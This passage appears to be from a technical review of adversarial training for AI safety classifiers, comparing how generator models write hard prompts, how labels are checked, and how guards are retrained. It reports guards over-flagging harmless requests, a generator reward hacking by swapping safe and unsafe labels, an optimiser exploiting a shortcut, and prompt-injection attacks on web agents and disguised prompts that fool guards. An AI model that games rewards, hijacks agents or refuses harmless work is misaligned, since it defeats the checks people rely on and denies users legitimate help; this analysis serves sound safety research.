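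The order of CHILLGuard's steps makes this more likely. Yu and colleagues first train the judge on the original generator's rewrites, then have it label the same rewrites again to find its mistakes. The rewrites it still gets wrong are those it couldn't learn even after training on the supposedly correct answers. Some will be difficult, but wrong labels also produce such errors. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by having the judge label new rewrites before it trains on them.

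Yu and colleagues also change the DPO loss. They argue that a fixed β treats easy and hard pairs alike, so they adjust it during training. Call the expression inside σ in the DPO loss the gap R. It is large when the generator already favours the preferred rewrite. The adjusted value is

β_M = β × σ(R̄_batch) / σ(R̄)

where R̄_batch is the average gap in the current batch of pairs, leaving out outliers, and R̄ is a running average over earlier batches. If the running average is 0 and the current batch averages 1, β rises by 46%. If the batch averages −1, β falls by 46%. The idea is to hold the generator back on pairs it has mastered and to let it move further on hard ones.

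It isn't clear that the formula gives hard pairs more weight. Yu and colleagues describe the adjustment as specific to each pair, but every pair in a batch gets the same β. Lowering β can also weaken a pair's effect on the generator. That effect is proportional to β × σ(−R), which gets smaller as β falls if the gap is below about 1.3. Hard batches may therefore get less weight at each step.

The results are better than this reasoning suggests, at least for the smallest judge. On the paper's own test set, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 of 82.7% with the adjusted loss and 72.6% with standard DPO. The 4-billion and 8-billion judges gained only about one point each from the adjusted loss. Yu and colleagues report one figure per setting, so the ten-point gain could partly reflect an unlucky run with standard DPO.

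### Rewarding the judge's loss directly

Ilin and colleagues trained their generator in two ways, starting with supervised fine-tuning. After training the judge, they calculated its loss on every training prompt and discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors or oddities. From the rest, they kept the prompts with above-average loss, which they call "hard but learnable". They fine-tuned the generator on these prompts, then used it to write 10,000 new examples for the judge. With this method, the generator learns to imitate prompts already known to be hard, but gets no feedback on its own attempts.

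Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback. The generator writes a batch of prompts, the judge's loss on each one becomes its reward, and the generator shifts towards whatever scored above average. Apple's team used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For prompt i in a batch, the normalised reward is

R_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the judge's loss on that prompt, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the losses in the batch. Losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, for example, become −0.62, −0.62, −0.49 and 1.73. The last prompt becomes more likely and the other three less likely. The paper's formula for r_i sums over words in a vocabulary, which is the form for a model that writes text. For a judge that chooses between two labels, the loss is just −log of the probability of the intended label, as in DuoGuard.

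GRPO usually compares several answers to the same instruction. Ilin and colleagues instead normalise rewards over the whole batch, so if a batch mixes requests for safe and unsafe text, prompts of both kinds are compared with each other. If the judge is worse at one kind, the generator gets most of its positive rewards from that kind.

The generator maximises

J = Σ clip(π_new / π_old, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × R_i − β × D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

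Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new generator and the one from the previous iteration give to prompt i. The clip function keeps their ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so changing a prompt's probability beyond that range doesn't increase the objective further. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_new / π_old) over text that the new generator writes. It is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β, again 0.01, sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

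The penalty compares each generator with its immediate predecessor, not with the original model. The generator could therefore change slightly in every iteration, incurring little penalty each time, and still end up far from the original model.

### Which mistakes count

The 2023 objective rewards the generator only for harmful prompts that the judge misses. The DuoGuard and Apple rewards count any disagreement between the judge and the intended label, including harmless prompts that the judge wrongly flags. CHILLGuard also counts both kinds of mistake.

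The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided search affects what the judge learns. If the judge relies on violent verbs, a one-sided search would find politely worded harmful requests. The judge would learn from these that a prompt can be harmful without a violent verb, but it could also reduce its loss on them by flagging more prompts of every kind. A two-sided search would also find harmless prompts that contain violent verbs, like the question about killing a Python process, and flagging those would increase the judge's loss.

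*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a way to get this contrast without a loop. Seventy-four open-source models write pairs of prompts, one risky and one harmless, that share surface features. The judge can't use those features to tell the two apart, so it has to rely on something else. But the pairs don't depend on any judge's mistakes, so some will cover distinctions the judge already makes.

A generator that searches only for harmful prompts still gives the judge some harmless examples. O'Neill and colleagues kept every prompt that their annotators called harmless, and their judge had almost no false alarms on the test set. But those harmless prompts were failed attempts at harmful ones, and nothing in the loop pushed the generator to make them difficult. *AgentPolicyForge* describes training batches with equal numbers of compliant and violating cases, which discourages the guard from flagging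 everything but doesn't by itself make the compliant cases hard.

Two-sided search is probably the better choice for a judge that will screen ordinary users, because over-flagging matters there and one-sided search doesn't address it. But two-sided search needs reliable labels for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If a harmful request is mislabeled as harmless in the training data, the judge learns to let similar requests through.

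### When the text falls apart

Ilin and colleagues tried PPO and REINFORCE before settling on GRPO. REINFORCE is a simpler method that raises the probability of each output in proportion to its reward. With both PPO and REINFORCE, the generator quickly collapsed when the rewards lacked diversity. Examples of the collapsed output include near-identical code comments repeated line after line, long strings of "and" and quotation marks, and pages of hash symbols.

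The reward doesn't require the text to make sense. The judge has to score every input, so even a string of punctuation can produce a high loss if the judge misclassifies it. Perez and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in 2022, when their generator kept using the same word but still wrote questions.

The judge's loss is never negative, so plain REINFORCE makes every prompt the generator writes more likely, including the bad ones. If the rewards are also similar, which prompts gain the most is a matter of chance. Those prompts then turn up more often in the next batch and gain again.

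Normalising the rewards partly solves this problem by making prompts with below-average rewards less likely, but it can also magnify noise. Losses of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 are practically the same, yet after normalisation they run from −1.34 to 1.34, a wider range than in the earlier example, where one prompt was much harder. The penalty for moving away from the previous model then has to stop the generator from adapting to meaningless differences.

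Ilin and colleagues distinguish two ways a generator can start producing meaningless text. In decay, it drifts too far from its base model, while in collapse, very large updates ruin it at once. The divergence penalty helps prevent both, and clipping mainly guards against large updates. But PPO normally includes clipping too, and many versions add a divergence penalty, so it is hard to tell which part of the GRPO setup accounts for the difference. Apple's team did not test the parts separately.

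### When the judge is too easy to beat

A generator's examples are only as sophisticated as the reward requires. Ilin and colleagues found that the judge needed at least three epochs of training before it was trained against the generator. With less, the generator could exploit the judge's weaknesses with trivial examples, and the judge then overfitted to them.

An undertrained judge has a high loss on many simple prompts, so the generator gets as much reward for an obvious request as for a subtle one, and obvious requests are easier to write. The judge then trains on thousands of similar, simple prompts and may learn their quirks rather than anything useful about harm. DuoGuard's preference pairs would have the same weakness, since a trivial rewrite that the judge misclassifies counts as much as an ingenious one. Deng and colleagues train the judge on a large collection of existing safety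 data before they use its mistakes to train the generator, so trivial rewrites should succeed less often.

### When the generator swaps the labels

GRPO prevented the collapse, but the judge still didn't improve the way Ilin and colleagues had expected. When they read the generated prompts, they found that the generator had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

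The generator gets a much higher reward for ignoring the requested label than for finding a real mistake by the judge. Suppose the instruction asks for a harmless prompt and the generator writes a blatantly harmful one. The judge is correctly 99% sure that the prompt is harmful, so it gives the intended label, "harmless", a probability of 1%, and the reward is −log 0.01, or 4.6. A truly harmless prompt that misleads the judge into being 80% sure of harm gets a reward of only 1.6, and it is much harder to write. The reward for ignoring the label also grows as the judge improves, reaching 6.9 when the judge is 99.9% certain.

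The judge then trains on these prompts with the wrong labels, so its correct answers count as errors. Its AUPR on ToxicChat, a test set of real messages to a chatbot, fell from 0.78 with supervised fine-tuning alone to 0.69 after two rounds of GRPO.

The paper's examples of the swap are less clear-cut than this account suggests. Ilin and colleagues print five prompts that the generator wrote when asked for safe text, and only one or two are arguably harmful. Another is a question about the history of mass shootings for a school project, which is the kind of harmless but hard example that a two-sided search should find. The generator may have both swapped some labels and found some real weaknesses, but Ilin and colleagues don't report how common each was.

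Apple's setup did little to prevent swaps. For unsafe text, Apple simply instructed the generator to write a prompt with unsafe content. For safe text, Apple instructed it to be responsible and then to write a prompt that sounded human-written. Neither instruction included a seed prompt for the generator to stay close to. DuoGuard's generator always works from a seed, and Deng and colleagues discard any rewrite whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters.

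The more direct remedy is to check the label before giving the reward. In the 2023 experiment, a human annotator did this, so a swapped prompt earned no reward. DuoGuard's harmfulness score automates this check, but the score comes from the untrained version of the generator and is only as good as that model's judgement. The problem also occurs outside Apple's system. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) reports runs in which attackers earned rewards without any confirmed violation of the policy they were supposed to break.

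The supervised method used by Ilin and colleagues had a partial defence, which was to discard the 20% of prompts with the highest loss. This would remove many swapped labels, because a good judge has its highest losses on prompts with wrong labels. The GRPO reward had no such limit on loss and was highest for those prompts. For the final judge that they tested on all their datasets, they went back to the generator trained by supervised fine-tuning.

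## How generated prompts get their labels, and what the resulting data look like

A generated prompt needs a label before the judge can train on it. Apple's generator produced wrong labels because it was rewarded for them, but any generator will sometimes write a harmless prompt when instructed to write a harmful one, or the reverse. The teams have used both people and language models to catch these cases, and the two methods differ in cost and in the errors they tend to make.

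### Who decides what a prompt is

In the 2023 experiment, a person read every prompt, which was practical because O'Neill and colleagues needed only 250 new ones. At half a minute per prompt, an annotator would need about two hours to label 250 prompts, but over 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to label the million that Apple generated.

The typical error in a human label is that it reflects one reader's opinion. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how often two annotators would have agreed on a prompt's label. They print some prompts that their annotators labelled harmful but that they themselves considered poor examples. Some were too simple to trick a model. Others were debate questions on matters of opinion, and labelling those harmful looks like a mistake, because the judge was supposed to let contentious questions through.

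In DuoGuard's loop, a rewrite inherits the label of its seed prompt. Rewrites therefore need no separate labeling, which matters when the seed data contain about two million examples. The typical error is label drift, where the rewrite has changed so much that the inherited label no longer fits. Deng and colleagues told their generator to write a brand new prompt inspired by the seed, not a translation, and to make it subtle and open to interpretation. These instructions make drift fairly likely, partly because some readers will find an ambiguous harmful prompt harmless.

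To catch drift, the untrained generator scores each rewrite from 1 (absolutely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Deng and colleagues keep rewrites of harmless seeds that score 1 or 2, and rewrites of harmful seeds that score 3 or more. They therefore keep a rewrite that scores 3 only if its seed was harmful. Borderline prompts will mostly enter the training data labeled harmful, which could teach the judge to flag too many prompts.

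The scoring instruction may also contain an error. It has a blank for the language, but one sentence in the printed version refers to French whatever language is filled in. If the team used it as printed, the model scored German and Spanish prompts partly by French norms.

Ilin and colleagues at Apple had several language models vote on whether each prompt was safe or unsafe, with each model giving a confidence level. They dropped a prompt meant to be safe only when the majority disagreed with high confidence, but dropped a prompt meant to be unsafe whenever the models failed to identify it as unsafe. Because the rule is looser for prompts meant to be safe, harmful prompts marked safe are more likely to remain in the data than harmless prompts marked unsafe.

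Voting takes several model calls per prompt. Ilin and colleagues don't say how many models voted or how accurate the votes were. If three models were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But language models learn from similar text and probably mislabel many of the same prompts. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be no more accurate than a single model. Dropping prompts the models disagree on also removes borderline prompts, which are the most important ones for training a judge.

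A validator has the narrower job of checking whether a prompt does what the generator was told to make it do. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a guard for web agents, which are language models that click and type on websites for a user. The guard looks for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a web page to hijack the agent, rather than harmful requests from users. Each attack starts with an assigned goal, such as leaking the user's information. The validator rejects an attack that misses its goal, looks out of place on the page or isn't a valid injection. Attacks that pass this check and get past the guard go into the guard's training data.

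Validating the attacks takes at least one extra model call per attempt, and the attacker gets up to five attempts at each example. The same model, Gemini-3-Flash, both writes and validates the attacks, so the typical error is a misread goal that it may well misread again while checking. The team aimed for ten successful attacks on each of 53 websites and simulated platforms, or 530 in all, which is few enough that people could have checked them.

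Cao and colleagues also missed a chance to find wrong labels in their main dataset of 177,585 examples. To get an explanation for each label, they had a model examine the page, give its reasoning and predict the label. If the prediction didn't match the label, the model received a hint and tried again. This procedure assumes the label is correct, but a label that the model repeatedly fails to predict may be wrong.

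### Why a better judge needs better labels

Wrong labels are most harmful among the prompts that the judge appears to misclassify, which are the only generated prompts that DuoGuard's judge trains on. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 rewrites, 50 of which (5%) no longer fit their inherited labels, and the judge classifies 95% of prompts correctly, whether or not their labels still fit. Both rates are assumptions, and none of the papers reports them.

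On average, the judge misclassifies 47.5 of the 950 rewrites with correct labels. It correctly classifies 47.5 of the 50 that have drifted, but these answers contradict the inherited labels and so look like mistakes. Half of the 95 apparent mistakes therefore come from wrong labels.

| Judge's accuracy | Real mistakes | Right answers that look like mistakes | Share of apparent mistakes that are wrong labels |
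|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

If d is the share of rewrites that have drifted and a is the judge's accuracy, the share of wrong labels among the apparent mistakes is

d × a / [d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − a)]

The share of the judge's apparent mistakes that are due to wrong labels reaches one half when the judge's error rate equals the drift rate. When the drift rate is higher, most of the apparent mistakes in the new training data have wrong labels, and training on them teaches the judge the wrong answer. For a judge that is 99% accurate, a label check would have to remove four in five of the drifted rewrites, and none of the others, to bring that share down to about half.

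The true share could be lower, because drifted prompts are probably borderline and the judge may be less accurate on them than on other prompts. It could also be higher, because a generator rewarded for making the judge disagree with a label may drift more as it trains, as Apple's did when it hacked its reward. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, which used human attackers, the share was about half.

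Filtering by loss runs into the same difficulty, because a judge has a high loss on hard prompts and on mislabelled ones alike. Besides simply discarding the top 20%, Ilin and colleagues tried to separate the two with a modified training objective,

J = L − H(L), where H(L) = −Σ p_n log p_n

L is the usual cross-entropy loss, and H(L) is the entropy of the losses in a batch. The paper leaves p_n undefined, but it is presumably prompt n's share of the batch's total loss. A judge trained this way on the WildGuard training set produced losses in three separate clumps, and the paper treats the clump with the highest losses as anomalies to remove.

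After this kind of cleaning, F1 rose on all four of Apple's test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard. AUPR fell slightly on two of them, so cleaning didn't consistently improve how the judge ranked prompts. Ilin and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded examples were mislabeled, so some may have been correctly labeled but difficult.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

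All of these checks depend on every prompt having a correct label. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt may be harmful in one culture and benign in another, and that annotators bring their own biases. People disagree even within a single project, as the modest agreement on prompt harm in the WildGuard test set showed.

Laws differ too. A prompt asking for advice on growing cannabis at home is about something legal in much of Canada but illegal in France. DuoGuard's generator adapts prompts to speakers of another language, but each adapted prompt keeps the label of its English seed. The only check on local norms is the score from the untrained generator.

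A prompt's label can also depend on how a team combines several opinions. If one of three annotators calls a prompt harmful, a majority vote, as used in the WildGuard test set, labels it harmless. Deng and colleagues would label it harmful if it came from BeaverTails, one of their sources of seed data, because they treat a BeaverTails prompt as unsafe if any of its labels is "unsafe". If three annotators each wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts, independently of one another, that rule wrongly flags about 14%.

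BeaverTails' annotators labelled questions together with answers, so the same question can appear with several answers, some safe and some unsafe. DuoGuard's rule labels a question harmful if it has even one unsafe answer, even if the question itself is harmless. The generator may then write eight "harmful" rewrites of that question.

A single label also covers very different kinds of text. DuoGuard's harmful seeds include hate speech, insults from Wikipedia discussions, titles of pornographic videos and posts by people who are suicidal. Many of these aren't requests. Someone who writes about suicide needs help, and simply blocking the message could make things worse. Deng and colleagues keep some of this information by sorting harmful examples into 12 categories, and a language model decides the unclear cases. The categories record the kind of harm, but not how serious it is or how many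 people disagreed.

A dataset could record disagreement by storing the share of annotators who called a prompt harmful. If two out of three did, a majority vote stores a 1, and the judge's loss is lowest when it predicts harm with probability 1. Storing 2/3 instead makes the loss lowest at a predicted probability of 2/3. O'Neill and colleagues had a related plan to look for clusters in people's opinions and find out whether disagreements average out over a group.

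### How varied the prompts are

To see what kinds of prompts their generator had written, O'Neill and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE and plotted them. Harmful and harmless prompts fell mostly into separate areas.

They took this as a sign that the embeddings capture something about harm, but it may also mean that the task was easy. If a general-purpose embedding already separates the two classes, a very simple classifier might do well on these prompts, which would help explain why ada had almost no false alarms. The paper doesn't compare ada with such a classifier.

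One exception in the plot was a question about whether narcotics can be used to manage stress, which shares its subject with many harmful prompts but could come from a patient. Another was a question about how attackers might exploit a secure communication channel, supposedly for a suspense novel. O'Neill and colleagues concede that this prompt's label depends on the annotator.

They also admit the prompts had limited variety, despite the generator's instructions. They suspect it kept returning to types of prompt that had already fooled the judge, and they suggest adding a penalty for repetition. As further evidence, they say the plot shows the prompts lying mostly on a low-dimensional surface. This is weak evidence compared with their own reading of the prompts, because t-SNE draws any data in as few dimensions as the user requests.

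Cao and colleagues measured what a lack of variety can cost. Their training data came from two sources. In one, they overlaid attacks such as pop-ups and banners on real websites. In the other, they hid attacks in the comments, emails and messages of simulated platforms. They trained the smaller of their two guards on each source alone and then on both, and measured its recall:

| Training data | Popup test (attacks in pop-ups) | VPI test (attacks in forms, messages and emails) |
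|---|---|---|
| User content only | 81.2% | 99.4% |
| Overlays only | 100% | 76.5% |
| Both | 99.7% | 98.7% |

Each guard did well on the kind of attack it had trained on and missed about a fifth of the other kind. The amount of data can't explain the misses, since either source was enough for near-perfect recall on its own test. A judge trained against a prompt generator that keeps repeating one successful trick would probably miss other kinds of attack in a similar way.

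### Generated prompts and real ones

Apple generated a million prompts, half safe and half unsafe, which is far more than the other teams report. A fifth were paraphrases of existing prompts. Models wrote the rest from a list of risks. They first expanded each risk into related concepts, then placed those concepts in realistic requests and varied the style.

Two details of this process could have harmed the labels or the judge. One of the paraphrasing instructions is to preserve the meaning but replace some words with offensive words that sound the same. That could easily make a harmless prompt offensive while it keeps its "safe" label. Ilin and colleagues also used ordinary models to write the safe prompts and uncensored models to write the unsafe ones. A judge could learn to tell them apart by recognising which model wrote each prompt, which would not help it classify prompts from real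 users.

More generated data didn't reliably help. The first row of the table is for a judge that trained on the original data alone.

| Generated prompts | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 200,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 500,000 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 million | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

On ToxicChat, F1 improved most with the first 100,000 prompts, then slowly declined as more were added. On WildGuard, the judge improved only with the full million prompts, and smaller amounts made it worse.

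Ilin and colleagues got much better results on ToxicChat by keeping only the generated prompts that resembled real ones. They calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In their formula, a generated prompt s stays in the training data if

max cos(f(s), f(r)) ≥ 0.60

where f gives the embedding and the maximum is over a small set of real prompts r. Their description in words differs slightly, as it compares each generated prompt with the average of the real prompts in its class. With the filter, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79.

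This is a large gain, but the real prompts came from ToxicChat's own validation set, so the filter selected training data that resembled the test. Ilin and colleagues report no results for the filtered data on the other test sets, and they don't compare it with a random selection of the same size. Since 100,000 unfiltered prompts worked better than a million, some of the gain may have come from using fewer prompts.

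A developer who knows what users typically write should still find such a filter useful. But it discards prompts unlike any in the real sample, and finding those is much of the reason for using an adversarial generator.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), of JPMorgan Chase, made realism the generator's main objective in *Fence*. They trained one guard to catch prompt injections in a search engine for financial reports, and another to catch off-topic questions to a customer chatbot. Their discriminator receives one real query and one generated query, identifies the real one and explains its choice. An optimiser uses that explanation to rewrite the generator's instructions so that the next queries look more real. This is closer to the original GAN than the other systems are, because the discriminator tests whether text is real, not whether it is harmful.

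Lakara and colleagues picked harmless queries from their logs and had the generator write only violations, so every real query is labelled harmless and every generated one unsafe. No further labelling is necessary, but a guard could learn these labels perfectly just by recognising machine-written text. Making the generated queries more realistic prevents this.

When Lakara and colleagues let the optimiser improve the discriminator's instructions too, it also found a shortcut. Its first revision instructed the discriminator to look for the harmful query, since the harmful query was always the generated one. The researchers therefore kept the discriminator's instructions fixed. Otherwise the generator might have learned to make its queries seem more real by making them less harmful, and all of them would still have been labelled "unsafe".

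Guards trained on data from the full method scored higher than guards trained on queries from a single pass of the generator. Their macro F1, the plain average of F1 for the two classes, was 0.92 versus 0.86 for prompt injection and 0.66 versus 0.45 for off-topic questions. The test queries were all real, so the guards can't have succeeded by spotting machine-written text.

The off-topic guard still wasn't very good. Its accuracy was 76%, and a guard that never flagged anything would have got 77%, because 154 of the 200 test queries were harmless. That never-flagging guard would have a macro F1 of about 0.44, so the model had learned almost nothing from the single-pass data. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test had only 46 off-topic queries.

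### Language balance and reuse

DuoGuard's seed data are 81.4% English, 8.9% French, 5.2% Spanish and 4.5% German. The prompts generated in the first round are 35% German, 27% French, 24% Spanish and 13% English. Part of this shift probably occurs because only rewrites the judge misclassifies enter the training data, and the judge was weaker in the languages it had seen least.

English makes up a larger share of the complete training set than these figures show, because the set also includes the seeds. There are about 1.7 million English seeds, so the generator would have to add roughly 1.75 million prompts in the new proportions to bring English down to half of the set. Deng and colleagues don't report how many it added.

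Tests with seed data alone suggest that balance matters. Adding French examples to English ones raised F1 on the French version of OpenAI's moderation test from 51.3% to 65.2%. It also raised the Spanish score by 7.4 points and the German score by 12.9, although this training included no examples in either language. Then adding Spanish and German data improved performance in those two languages but slightly lowered it overall.

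DuoGuard's prompts take a long time to generate, so it would be useful to train other judges on them too. In principle, other judges might gain less, because the generator targeted the mistakes of one particular judge. Deng and colleagues trained two other base models on the full dataset. The 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 reached an average F1 of 75.7% in English and between 71.3% and 74.4% in the other languages. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, which is three times the size of the original judge, reached 76.2% in English and between 73.7% and 75.0% in the others.

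The original judge scored 74.9% in English, so the larger Qwen model gained little from its size. The comparison in German is unclear because the paper gives the original judge's average as 71.9% in one table and 73.9% in another. The individual test scores support the lower figure.

For comparison, Deng and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a guard model that Meta built from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama. It averaged about 45% in every language, some 30 points below the model trained on DuoGuard's data. But that data also includes the two million seeds, which contain the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, two of the six tests. Deng and colleagues report no results for the same Llama and Qwen models trained on the seeds alone, which would be needed to tell how much the generated prompts contributed.

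## How the judge is retrained, and whether the two models settle

Once the generated prompts have labels, the judge can train on them. Each team has to decide which new prompts to use, how much older data to mix in, and whether to continue from the last judge or start again from the base model, the general-purpose language model that the judge was built on.

| | New examples in each round | Older data | Starting weights |
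|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Every labelled prompt | All of it | The last judge |
| Deng and colleagues (DuoGuard) | Only rewrites the judge misclassified | All of it | The base model |
| *DARWIN* (DARWIN-Guard) | Disguised prompts, whether or not they fooled the judge | The undisguised original of each prompt | The last judge |

### Which examples enter an update

In the 2023 experiment, the judge trained on every prompt that the annotators labelled, including those it had already got right. Each round, O'Neill and colleagues added 50 new prompts to the existing data and fine-tuned the current judge on the combined set. The share of new prompts fell from a quarter of the data in round one to an eighth in round five. By the end, ada had made 35 passes over the seed prompts (10 at the start and 5 in each round) but only 5 over the newest ones.

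DuoGuard's judge trains only on the seeds, the rewrites it misclassified, and the mistakes from earlier rounds. Each time, Deng and colleagues discard the old judge and train a new one from the base model, making two passes over all the examples, old and new. They restart for stability, a practice they take from research on mathematical reasoning.

Leaving out the prompts that the judge gets right saves training time, and the judge would learn little from them because their loss is already low. But it changes the balance between the classes. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 rewrites, half of them harmful, and the judge misses 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. The new training data will then contain 100 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones. Because 83% of the added prompts are harmful, the retrained judge will tend to flag more. This is the right correction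 if the judge was too lenient, but it can go too far and make the judge wrongly flag more harmless prompts.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that deliberately shifts the balance between harmful and harmless training examples. It updates a guard model of 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor Technologies sells to businesses. When staff confirm that the guard is failing on a new type of prompt, language models write about 4,000 examples of that type, half harmful and half harmless. The deployed guard labels them, which shows whether it mostly misses harm or mostly raises false alarms, and the system weights the batch towards the kind of example the guard gets wrong more often. It then trains the deployed guard on this batch to produce the next version. In tests, weighting the batch the opposite way made the updated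 guard worse.

DARWIN-Guard gets a new batch of 500 prompts in each of 20 rounds. The attacker has up to 20 attempts at disguising each source prompt so that the guard mislabels it. The first successful attempt goes into the batch, or the last one if they all fail. Training data therefore doesn't run out as the guard improves, which can happen in DuoGuard, but a growing share of it will be prompts that the guard already labels correctly. The guard makes one pass over each batch, or about 16 weight updates per round.

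### Forgetting

A network that trains on new examples can get worse at what it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) traces to a report by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It happens because the network uses the same weights for every task. If a judge trains only on this round's prompts, the loss measures only its errors on those prompts, so it doesn't penalize changes that correct them but make the judge worse on last round's prompts.

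The usual remedies fall into three groups. The first adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or for giving different answers from the earlier model. The second, replay, mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data, so a change that makes the model worse on those examples raises the loss. The third gives each new task its own parameters.

DuoGuard retrains the judge from the base model on all the data each round, which is the most extreme form of replay. The judge sees old and new examples in the same run, so none is more recent than the others. But each round takes about as long as training the first judge, and longer as the data grow. O'Neill and colleagues also replayed everything, which was easy with 400 prompts.

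*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that replaying too many safety examples makes a language model refuse more harmless requests. Those findings concern models that answer users, but a judge repeatedly retrained on a replay collection of mostly harmful prompts could plausibly start to flag more harmless ones.

Some judges seem to work without a restart. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that learned ten types of attack one after another, each time continuing from its last version. Its defence success rate averaged 98%, even when training on each attack stopped as soon as the rate reached 95%. This rate measures only resistance to attacks, so the guard could have kept it high by flagging more prompts of every kind.

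The DARWIN team starts each round from the previous weights to preserve what the guard has learned. This can't be enough by itself, since a model that continues training from its previous weights can still forget. It probably helps more that half of each batch consists of undisguised prompts and that the attacker can still draw old strategies from its pool. The team also ran every saved version of the attacker against every saved version of the guard, much as Kiela and colleagues had recommended for human attacks. Later guards resisted the earlier attackers better than earlier guards did, so they don't seem to have forgotten much about those attackers.

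Developers can also avoid changing the weights they have already trained. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate expert model for each new threat, freezing the existing experts and updating only the router that chooses between them. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the guard fixed and instead updates a memory of user-reported corrections. Both methods would still produce wrong answers if the router sent a prompt to the wrong expert or the memory applied a correction too broadly.

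### Over-flagging

A judge can also become unusable by flagging harmless prompts, even if it still detects every earlier attack it is tested on. Adversarial training encourages this if all the disguised prompts in the data are harmful, because disguise is then a reliable sign of harm.

DARWIN-Guard's training disguises harmless prompts as well. For an original prompt x with label y and a disguised version x̃, the guard minimises

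L = E[−log p(y | x̃)] + λ E[−log p(y | x)]

where p is the probability that the guard gives the correct label, and the averages run over harmful and harmless prompts alike. The first term is the error on the disguised prompts and the second is the error on the originals. The team sets λ to 1, so both count equally. In practice, each batch of 500 holds 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in disguise, plus the 250 originals.

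With these proportions, treating all disguised prompts as more likely to be harmful increases the total loss. Suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 for a disguised harmful prompt and 0.40 for each of nine disguised harmless ones. The total loss on the ten prompts is 9.5. If the guard becomes more likely to label any disguised prompt harmful, the probabilities of the correct label might change to 0.60 for the harmful prompt and 0.15 for each harmless one. The loss on the harmful prompt falls, but the total rises to 17.6. To reduce the total, the guard has to learn to distinguish the harmful prompt from the other nine.

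The team then removed parts of the harmless data and measured how many harmless prompts the guard let through. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign of harmless requests that a guard could easily mistake for harmful ones.

| Training data | PIQA prompts passed | JBB-Benign prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
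| No harmless prompts at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The bottom row is the least surprising, because a guard that trains only on harmful prompts can minimise its loss by flagging everything. This one probably passed as many prompts as it did only because it started from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model. The middle row is more informative, because that guard still trained on ordinary harmless prompts, yet it blocked almost a fifth of the PIQA questions, which aren't disguised and have nothing to do with harm. Perhaps it had learned to flag any unusual format, since the PIQA prompts combine a question with its answer choices.

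Part of the drop may come from a change in the share of harmful prompts. That share is 10% in the full data, but it rose to 18% if the team removed the disguised harmless prompts without replacing them. The higher share would make the guard flag more prompts even if disguises played no role. Replacing the disguised prompts with ordinary harmless ones would separate the two explanations. The settings list a single random seed, so it is hard to say how much the scores would vary between runs, though differences of about 20 points are unlikely to be noise.

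Recall on harmful prompts rose when the harmless data were removed, which *DARWIN* attributes to more conservative filtering rather than a better understanding of intent. A team that measured only recall would have preferred the worse guards.

Even the full version of DARWIN-Guard blocks one in five of the JBB-Benign prompts. YuFeng-XGuard, the rival guard with the next-best recall, does worse, blocking 41%. But DARWIN-Guard had an advantage on this kind of test because its harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection built to identify models that refuse too much.

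The Sangfor system also relies on harmless examples, and adjusts them to the type of failure. If attackers have found a new disguise, most of the harmless examples are ordinary safe requests in that disguise. If the failure involves a new harmful topic, such as help with illegal gambling, every harmless example is on the same topic, such as a request for advice on avoiding gambling. Ming and colleagues argue that unrelated harmless prompts would let the guard tell harmful from harmless by topic alone.

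### The game between generator and judge

If each model keeps adapting to the other, the process might go on forever or might reach a point where neither has any reason to change. O'Neill and colleagues proved nothing about where their loop leads. Deng and colleagues state the game precisely and prove a theorem about it. Their objective is

min over p_θ, max over p_φ of: E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β D_KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

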